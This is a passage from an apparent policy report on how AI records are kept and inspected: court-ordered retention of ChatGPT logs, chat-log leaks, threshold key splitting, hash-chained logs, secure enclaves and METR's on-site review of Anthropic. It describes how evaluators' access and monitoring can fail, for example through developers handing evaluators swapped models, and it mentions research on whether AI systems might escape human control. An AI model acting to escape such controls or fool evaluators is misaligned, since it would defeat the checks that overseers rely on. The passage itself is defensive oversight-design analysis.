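In a later dispute over a different set of conversations, the publishers asked for a sample of 120 million ChatGPT logs, and OpenAI offered 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to search those 20 million and hand over only the relevant conversations. On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details. OpenAI protested that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case. Wang refused to reconsider in December, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

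The sampled conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order. OpenAI had kept them in the ordinary course of business because their users had not deleted them, so ending the order did not protect them. According to Wang's December decision, OpenAI retained tens of billions of consumer logs in total, so the sample was a small part of what a court could have ordered it to produce.

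A protective order required the publishers' lawyers to keep the logs confidential. Removing names protects chat logs less well than it protects the SEC's trade records, because names in a chat can appear anywhere in the text instead of in a separate field. If software missed an identifying detail in one conversation in a thousand, a hypothetical rate, the sample of 20 million would still contain 20,000 identifiable conversations. The lawyers and their experts also become custodians of the logs, so a break-in at a law firm could expose them without a breach of OpenAI's systems.

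### Deletion and forward secrecy

Deleting a conversation protects its author much as forward secrecy protects an encrypted call by deleting the keys after use. A company that has destroyed every copy of a conversation cannot later lose it to a thief or produce it for a court.

The preservation order suspended that safeguard. A thief who broke into the right system in September 2025 could have taken a conversation that a user had deleted in April. Another litigant or a government agency could also have asked for the stored data, even though the judge had ordered OpenAI to keep it for a copyright case. OpenAI said it held the data in a separate, secure system and that only a small legal and security team could access it. Those precautions lower the risk of theft but do not prevent a later legal demand.

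The stored conversations were in one respect more exposed than calls under key escrow, because OpenAI's store contained the text itself, while a thief with escrowed keys would also have needed recordings of the calls. But the order was public and, unlike key escrow, was not meant to be permanent.

OpenAI already held tens of billions of conversations that nobody had deleted, so the order probably increased the number a thief could take only modestly. It may have increased the harm a theft could do by more, because people often have a reason for deleting a conversation.

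### Demands under older laws

Regulators can also obtain safety records without an AI law. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The agency was relying on its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices.

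The state exemptions from public records laws cover only the state's copy of a report. A subpoena can still reach the developer's own copy, along with the emails and test results behind it. An agency may therefore obtain records that the company wrote for a different purpose.

Companies have a reason to write less, because an engineer's frank description of a failure may help colleagues fix it but also become evidence in a future lawsuit. A company's lawyers may prefer that engineers discuss failures by phone. Laws that require specific records partly solve this problem, since the company must keep them even when they are embarrassing. The three state laws require records of incidents and summaries of risks, but mostly let developers decide how much detail to keep about their tests.

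### Two leaks of chat logs

In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had left a database open to the internet without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chat history in readable form and secret keys for other systems. Software can write many log entries for each conversation, so the database may have held fewer than a million conversations. The entries went back about three weeks, to 6 January. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz reported it.

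A larger exposure involved Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes its users' questions to models made by other companies. 404 Media reported in early 2026 that a security researcher had been able to access about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users because the app's maker had misconfigured its database. An app like this keeps its own copy of each conversation, which may survive for years even if the company that runs the model deletes its copy after 30 days.

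Researchers found the opening in both cases, and it is unclear whether criminals had found it first. Nobody has linked either leak to a retention law. But the leaks show that companies can expose large numbers of conversations through simple mistakes, and a rule requiring them to keep conversations longer would have left more conversations at risk.

### What a longer retention period adds

Suppose that a chatbot's users have 10 million conversations a day, an invented figure, and that the company destroys each conversation after a fixed period. An intruder copies everything in the store on the first day and then copies each new conversation until someone notices. The number of conversations exposed is

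daily conversations × (retention period + length of the break-in),

with both times in days. The table uses two lengths taken from real break-ins at US agencies. The intruder at CISA was active for two days, and the one in the bank regulator's email stayed for about 21 months, or 640 days.

| Retention period | Exposed in a 2-day break-in | Exposed in a 640-day break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 320 million | 6.7 billion |
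| Six months (183 days) | 1.85 billion | 8.23 billion |
| Five years (1,825 days) | 18.27 billion | 24.65 billion |

Cutting the retention period from six months to 30 days reduces the loss by 83% in the short break-in but by only 19% in the long one. An intruder who stays for 21 months can collect conversations as they arrive, before the company deletes them. A short retention period therefore works best at a company that also notices intruders quickly.

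The effect looks different to a user who wants to know whether a particular conversation will leak. If there is a 5% chance each year (again an invented figure) of a break-in that exposes the whole store, a conversation kept for 30 days has about a 0.4% chance of being exposed. For a conversation kept for five years, the chance is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%.

### The case for keeping records

Quickly destroying all records would protect users, but it would also protect careless developers. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes how lawmakers may fix bad rules in place if they act too early and leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to help by producing evidence. Companies manage the risks and disclose their reasoning, and government bodies check those disclosures. Officials can check very little if the underlying records are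 gone.

Investigators of an event like OpenAI's Hugging Face incident of July 2026 need to know which instructions the model received, which tools it used, what the monitoring software detected and when employees found out. Most of that comes from logs of the company's own test, so the company can keep those records without storing any customer conversations.

OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the AI Act required a report in that case but may not require one for future incidents. A company that kept its logs for only six months may have nothing left to show officials who first hear about an incident a year later from a journalist or a former employee.

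A retention period therefore has to be longer than it usually takes to discover a problem. For security logs, 30 days is too short. Even the EU minimum of six months would not have preserved logs from the start of the break-in at the bank regulator.

### Shorter periods, fewer fields and redaction

The needs of users and investigators conflict less if a company keeps different records for different periods. It can keep test results, incident files and records of who opened the model weights for years, because they contain little about the public and investigators often need them long after they were made. It could delete ordinary conversations after 30 days unless its monitoring software or an employee had flagged them as part of a possible incident.

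Flagging misses harm that nobody has recognised yet. If a model has been giving subtly dangerous medical advice, the relevant conversations may look ordinary until patients fall ill. Keeping a random sample would help. A company that handles 10 million conversations a day and keeps one in 1,000 for two years would hold 7.3 million conversations instead of 7.3 billion. Investigators could use the sample to estimate how common a fault had been, although they would probably not find a particular victim's conversation.

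Courts can narrow their orders in a similar way. Wang's first order covered nearly every consumer because nobody could tell in advance which deleted conversations contained newspaper articles. The publishers mainly wanted to know whether people who deleted their chats used ChatGPT differently. An early random sample of deleted conversations might have answered that question with far less stored data.

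Companies can also record less about each event. The EU's minimum log for biometric identification includes the input that led to a match, but not the images of everyone else. If a camera scans 50,000 faces and matches three, a provider that keeps only the minimum stores three images. A leak could not expose the other 49,997 images, though the three people who were matched are the ones it would be most likely to harm. Flux Point Studios advises providers to log only what the Act's stated purposes require and to replace names with codes where possible.

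A narrow log for a chatbot might record the time, an account code, the model version, the tools used and whether a safety filter activated, but not the text of the conversation. Such a log would show, for example, that a filter had failed to respond for three days, but not what the model told people in that time, so the company would still need to keep some full conversations.

Under the state laws, redaction protects only the published document. A developer can black out a description of a weakness before publishing its framework, but it must keep the original for five years. A thief who found those originals in one folder could see which passages the company considered too dangerous to publish. A developer would do better to store them separately, encrypt each one under its own key, and destroy the key after five years. It can also make the log tamper-evident, so investigators can tell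 if someone has altered or removed an entry.

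## Ways to give access without a single holder of the secret

A developer that encrypts its old logs must decide who keeps the keys. If one official keeps them all, the result is key escrow. There are four main ways to avoid that. Several custodians can each hold part of a key. The developer can hold the logs and publish only a cryptographic fingerprint of them. Testers can run a model on a machine that doesn't give them access to the model's weights. Or inspectors can examine the files at the developer's offices without removing them.

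### Two points on a line

Unlike Clipper's two-part split, a threshold scheme lets a set number of custodians rebuild a secret without the others. The usual method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it.

1. A computer picks a random number, say 5, and draws a line that starts at a height of 7 and climbs 5 with each step.
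2. It gives each custodian the height of the line at one place: 12 after one step, 17 after two and 22 after three. It then erases the line.
3. Any two custodians can redraw the line. Heights of 12 and 17 mean that it climbs 5 per step, so one step before 12 it was at 7.

A thief who steals only the 12 can draw a line through it from any starting height, so every secret is still possible. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so even the size of a part gives no hint about the secret. If three custodians are required instead of two, the computer uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

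An AI developer could encrypt the whole weights file with an ordinary key and split only the key, which is tiny. A thief would then need two key parts and the encrypted file. The scheme is weakest at the start, because the computer that makes the parts has the whole key, as Clipper's programming workstation did.

### Three custodians and a shared flaw

Suppose, as an invented example, that each of three custodians has a 5% chance of a breach in a given year. If all three hold full copies of the key, a thief needs to breach only one, so the chance of losing the key is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, almost three times the risk with a single custodian.

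With a two-of-three split, the thief has to breach at least two holders. The chance of breaching exactly two is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, and the chance of breaching all three is 0.05³. Together, these come to about 0.7%.

A breach at one custodian often makes a breach at the others more likely, which this calculation doesn't account for. The custodians may all use the same remote-login device, like the one an intruder used to get into CISA's chemical-plant system, or the same security scanner, like the one through which the European Commission lost its cloud key. If there is a 1% chance that thieves breach every custodian at once through a shared flaw, the risk for the two-of-three split becomes 1 − (0.99 × 0.99275), or about 1.7%.

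| Arrangement | Risk if breaches are independent | Risk with a 1% shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One custodian with the whole key | 5% | 6% |
| Three custodians, each with the whole key | 14.3% | 15.1% |
| Any two of three custodians | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Any three of five custodians | 0.1% | 1.1% |

The shared flaw barely changes the risk when each custodian holds a full copy, but it more than doubles the risk for the two-of-three split. It also keeps the risk from falling below 1%, however many custodians the designers add, so after the first few they would do better to make the custodians less alike.

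*Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler, 2019), a design for letting police unlock phones, proposes a varied set of custodians made up of courts, government agencies, civil rights groups and universities. These bodies would probably use different computers, and a minister could not easily give orders to all of them. The custodians can approve a request but cannot unlock anything. Their approval reveals which other people's phones, chosen at random in advance, must help with the unlocking. The police then have to find those phones and get a digital signature from each one. Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler wanted the process to be slow and embarrassing enough that nobody would repeat it thousands of times.

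An AI regulator could borrow this phone-access design's separation between approving access and carrying it out. A university could hold part of the key and vote on requests without ever receiving a model. The design requires at least one honest custodian and a country where people trust some independent institutions.

Other cryptographers have tried to limit access by making it expensive. Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler describe a 2018 scheme by Wright and Varia in which police would have to spend between $1,000 and $1 million on computing to read each message. That might deter mass surveillance, but it would not protect a model, because a thief would have to pay only once. The most advanced commercial models already cost tens of millions of dollars to train in early 2025, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025).

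### When the key is whole again

As with escrowed keys, some computer eventually has to combine the parts. If there is a 2% chance that a thief has access to that computer, the total risk in the example with the shared flaw rises from 1.7% to 3.7%.

Some encryption methods let each custodian do part of the decryption on its own premises, so that nobody ever assembles the key. This protects everything else the key can open, but not the material the custodians have just decrypted, because that has to appear in readable form on somebody's computer.

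Threshold schemes suit logs that officials may never need to read much better than models that inspectors want to use every day. If each month's logs have a separate key, officials expose only the month they open, which is tolerable. But a computer ordinarily has to load all of a model's weights to run it, so each test exposes the whole model.

### An AI agent's owner, split between two agencies

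China has built a system that splits a smaller secret, the identity of the person behind an AI agent (a program that acts for someone, for example by buying things). Two government bodies each hold half of the record, according to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026).

1. The Ministry of Public Security's identity service verifies a person once. For the agent registry, it uses a reference code that no other service receives.
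2. The person registers the agent's public key. The State Information Center, a separate agency, stores the link between the agent and the code but not the person's name.
3. The agent signs its actions. A shop can check that a verified person or company is responsible for the agent, but cannot find out who.
4. If the agent commits fraud, a legal authority has to compel both agencies, one to supply the code behind the agent and the other to supply the name behind the code.

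A thief who stole the State Information Center's records would get a list of agents and codes, while one who stole the ministry's records would get names but not agents. Someone who stole a shop's records could trace everything an agent had done there, because the agent's signatures all carry the same identifier, but would not learn who owned the agent.

He and colleagues compare the system with the objections that Abelson and colleagues raised in 1997 and 2015. They think the split answers the objection about concentrated targets and partly answers the one about complexity. They say they address the objection about precedent but do not resolve it. They also concede that the barrier between the agencies is organisational. A state that can give orders to both agencies can identify anyone, and mathematics cannot prevent it from doing so improperly.

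He and colleagues correctly add that a threshold scheme has the same weakness if all its custodians are in one country. But they overstate how well they have answered the objection about targets. A foreign intelligence service that wanted the whole register would have to steal from two agencies instead of one, but the calculation above of how much that helps holds only if the two do not share a flaw. They also argue that compelling two agencies leaves a record in both. That would restrain officials only if somebody outside the government could read the records.

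The paper appeared before the system's public launch, which its operators had planned for the third quarter of 2026, so it has no data on how the system performs. Two of the paper's four authors work for bodies that help run the system.

### Fingerprints of a log

Often a regulator only needs to be sure that the developer has not rewritten a log, so it may not need to hold the log itself. A cryptographic hash function can show that the log is unchanged. This is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short number, and changing one character of the file gives a completely different number. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to alter a file without changing its number.

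1. At midnight the developer's system takes the day's log, adds the previous day's fingerprint, and computes a new fingerprint from the two together.
2. The developer publishes the number or sends it to several outside bodies.
3. A year later, investigators ask for the log of 3 March. They repeat the calculation and compare the result with the published number.

Each fingerprint depends on the previous one, so a developer that rewrote the log for 3 March would also have to change every fingerprint it had published since.

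The fingerprints are useless to a thief unless the log entries are easy to guess. If an entry can only be "filter worked" or "filter failed", an outsider can compute the fingerprint of each and see which one matches. Developers can prevent this by adding a long, secret random number to each entry. The method adds almost no risk, but it doesn't reduce the existing risk that someone steals the log itself from the developer.

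A variation lets a developer prove one entry without showing the others. The system computes a fingerprint for each entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one number is left to publish. In a log of a million entries, proving a single entry takes only about 20 other fingerprints. A developer could show a court one conversation and prove that it was in the log on the day in question. The method also works under a rule that companies must delete conversations after 30 days, because nobody can recover the text from the fingerprint once the developer destroys the entry and its random number.

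The method cannot prove that a log was accurate or complete. A developer that publishes the fingerprint at midnight can edit the day's entries until then. In Athens, the intruders turned off the logs and alarms, and a fingerprint of the resulting log would have been valid. Precautions such as numbering the entries and having the system write one every minute, even when nothing happens, make gaps easier to spot. If a developer claims that a log never existed, the published fingerprint is evidence that it did.

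Fingerprints can also make it harder for officials to abuse their access. Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler mention a system by Frankle and colleagues that records secret surveillance in a tamper-proof ledger. The public can check that the authorities followed the rules by using zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the evidence. A regulator could keep a similar ledger of each time someone opened a developer's logs, which would give some protection against a dishonest insider with a valid password.

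### Secrets on both sides of a test

A log records only what a model has already done. To learn what else it can do, evaluators have to run it on test questions, which they too need to keep secret. If the developer sees the questions, its next model may be trained on them and could then get high scores without being more capable. Questions about cyberattacks may also be dangerous in themselves.

Bucknall and colleagues define this as a mutual privacy problem. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private and R_E the information that the evaluator requires. Let P_E and R_M be the evaluator's private information and the owner's requirements. A mutual privacy problem exists when

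P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅,

meaning that each side requires something the other wants to hide. The argument over logging in the EU's inspection rules is an example. The Commission wants to hide its questions, and the provider wants to watch for thieves.

Bucknall and colleagues found that existing methods of outside evaluation seldom protect the evaluator. When the organisers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model, they used only their "semi-private" questions and held back the fully private ones, because every question sent through a company's interface passes through the company's computers.

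### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is hardware that runs a computation while hiding its data from the machine's operator. In principle it can protect both sides.

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a testing program.
2. The chip loads the program and signs a statement that identifies exactly which program is running. Both sides check the signature.
3. The developer sends the weights in encrypted form, and the evaluator sends the questions in the same way. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
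4. The enclave runs the test and releases the results that both sides agreed on, such as a score for each subject.
5. The enclave erases the weights and the questions.

Someone who broke into the rest of the computer would find encrypted data and the test results. The results can be sensitive, since an attacker could use a list of subjects on which a model gives dangerous help to decide where to start. A thief who found a flaw in the chip could take both the weights and the test questions.

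The scheme also depends on the chip's manufacturer. Anyone who stole the manufacturer's signing secrets might be able to make an ordinary computer pass for an enclave, and both sides would then send their data to it. With an enclave, no regulator or evaluator has to hold the weights, but everyone has to rely on a chip company that may supply the whole industry. Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler accept a similar dependence in their phone design, where the manufacturer may be curious but must not sabotage the hardware.

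Agreeing on a program is also difficult. The developer has to read it before it runs, because an evaluator could write a "test" that prints the weights. But reading the program may show the developer what the evaluator is looking for. The two sides could partly solve this by agreeing to strictly limit how much data the program can output.

Enclaves are also inconvenient because, as Charnock and colleagues note, all the parties have to be online at the same time. They think enclaves and similar tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently and take less work to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale.

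### Remote interfaces and swapped models

A remote interface is simpler. The model stays on the developer's computers, and evaluators send requests over a network. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels that combine access to the model with information about how the developer made it. A stolen login would give a thief more at each successive level.

| Level | What evaluators can do and learn | What a thief with the login could do |
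|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Put questions to the model, with minimal background information | Use a model before its release, perhaps a version without safeguards |
| AL2 | Also see some internal values, with substantial information | Also work out parts of the design |
| AL3 | See all the internals and retrain the model, with comprehensive information | Also remove safeguards by retraining, and learn how the developer built the model |

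At every level, the developer can cancel a stolen login and leave the thief without a working model, as long as the interface does not let the weights out. Limiting outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day helps, because copying a two-terabyte model would then take 200 days.

The length of access also matters. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluation periods ranged from less than a week to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A longer test gives a thief more time to use a stolen login, but evaluators who have only a few days may miss a dangerous ability.

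As in an EU inspection, the developer could also give remote evaluators a different model from the one it sells. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version a unique identifier that reveals nothing about its design. But if the developer assigns the identifier, it could dishonestly put the same one on two models. A fingerprint of the weights, computed inside an enclave, would be harder to fake. The public service would need the same check, or evaluators would not know whether customers were using the model they had tested.

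### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The oldest alternative is to send inspectors to the developer's premises, where they read files and run tests but take away only their conclusions. In 2026 Anthropic gave this kind of access to METR, a non-profit evaluator, though no law required it to.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's review of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The data included training statistics, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential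 RSI in 2027* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's published report. In return, METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", although METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

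The access still revealed something the public could not have known. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was accelerating the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), that version put the central estimate just below two and said it seemed plausible that the company had passed two overall. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

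### What a thief could take from the inspectors

In mid-October Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access like that of its employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six received company equipment and a workspace. If they keep their notes on that equipment, a burglar at METR's office would find little of Anthropic's material. A thief could still bribe or blackmail one of the six, or steal a login.

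Evaluators who keep material on their own systems are more exposed. METR (2026) described its precautions in February. When a developer gives it access to an unreleased model, staff call the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers on that evaluation can see what the model writes. METR also makes a separate private copy of its testing software for each evaluation, so someone who broke into one project would not automatically get the others. Its list of possible slips includes putting sensitive words in a calendar entry, which then appears on the screen outside a meeting room.

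In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that staff had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that they got nothing sensitive and calls both incidents near-misses. These incidents involved one small organisation in one year, but they support the prediction that attackers take an interest in anyone who holds several developers' secrets.

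Inspectors also remember what they learn. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally pass it on. Locks and enclaves can't prevent that, although a company can limit what each evaluator sees.

### Who decides what inspectors see

Each of these designs keeps material with the developer, which gives the developer some control over the conclusions. It may choose the files, the model version, the dates and the words that outsiders can publish. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Developers can also refuse outside testing. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*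 (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing.

Other developers have this influence too. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that when outsiders assess non-public information, developers can substantially affect the timing, scope and publication of the work.

A review by METR (2026) is evidence that negotiated access can still produce unwelcome findings. In May 2026, METR reviewed the research section of an earlier Anthropic risk report and decided that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the small sample and the wording of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on. But outsiders see only published reviews, and cannot tell how many criticisms an evaluator softened to be invited back.

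A better reply is that where the material stays is a separate matter from who chooses what to look at. Anthropic could withdraw METR's access because the arrangement was voluntary, not because the files were in Anthropic's offices. Bank examiners read sensitive documents on a bank's premises, and the bank cannot make the examiners leave. The EU's access list lets the Commission decide which parts of a model to examine without taking a copy of any of them.

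Inspectors are much more likely to find problems if they choose which files to see. Suppose a developer has 1,000 incident files, and ten of them contradict its public account. If the developer picks 50 files to show, inspectors may see none of the ten. If the inspectors pick 50 at random, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one, and with 200 files the chance is 89%. Fingerprints also prevent the developer from rewriting a file undetected after learning that inspectors have picked it. Neither measure helps if employees never wrote the incident down.

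Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms, and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and the industry. They also propose a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They rank audits by four assurance levels. The first matches the best current practice, and the second requires more private information and less reliance on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible, so for now even a good audit leaves some room for a developer to mislead. Several of the researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, and would gain from more demand for audits, but admitting this limitation does not help them sell audits.

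Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could read information too sensitive to show even to auditors and give them a summary. Anyone who stole the auditors' files would then get only the summary. But the auditors would need to know that the developer had not tampered with the summarising system, which raises the problem of swapped models again.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, objects to keeping evidence about AI risk secret, and better inspectors would not remove the objection. Unlike financial auditors, who can apply settled rules, researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If the evidence stays secret, other researchers cannot argue about how to interpret it, and the rules never become settled. In *An update on independent evaluators*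 (2026), Anthropic says it does not publish everything because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The risk of helping malicious actors is a much stronger reason than commercial sensitivity for withholding evidence about a public danger.

Giving evidence to a parliamentary committee in confidence is a middle course between publishing it and leaving it with the evaluator. A British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, refused on 4 December 2026 but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December and arguing that a reason not to publish something is not a reason to keep it from a committee.

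Keeping a copy in the committee's files would create another opportunity for theft, and Parliament's computers might be easier to break into than Anthropic's. The members could avoid that risk by reading the report in a room at the company's London office, with their phones left outside. Anthropic would then have to explain whether it objected to the extra copy or to the members knowing what the report says.
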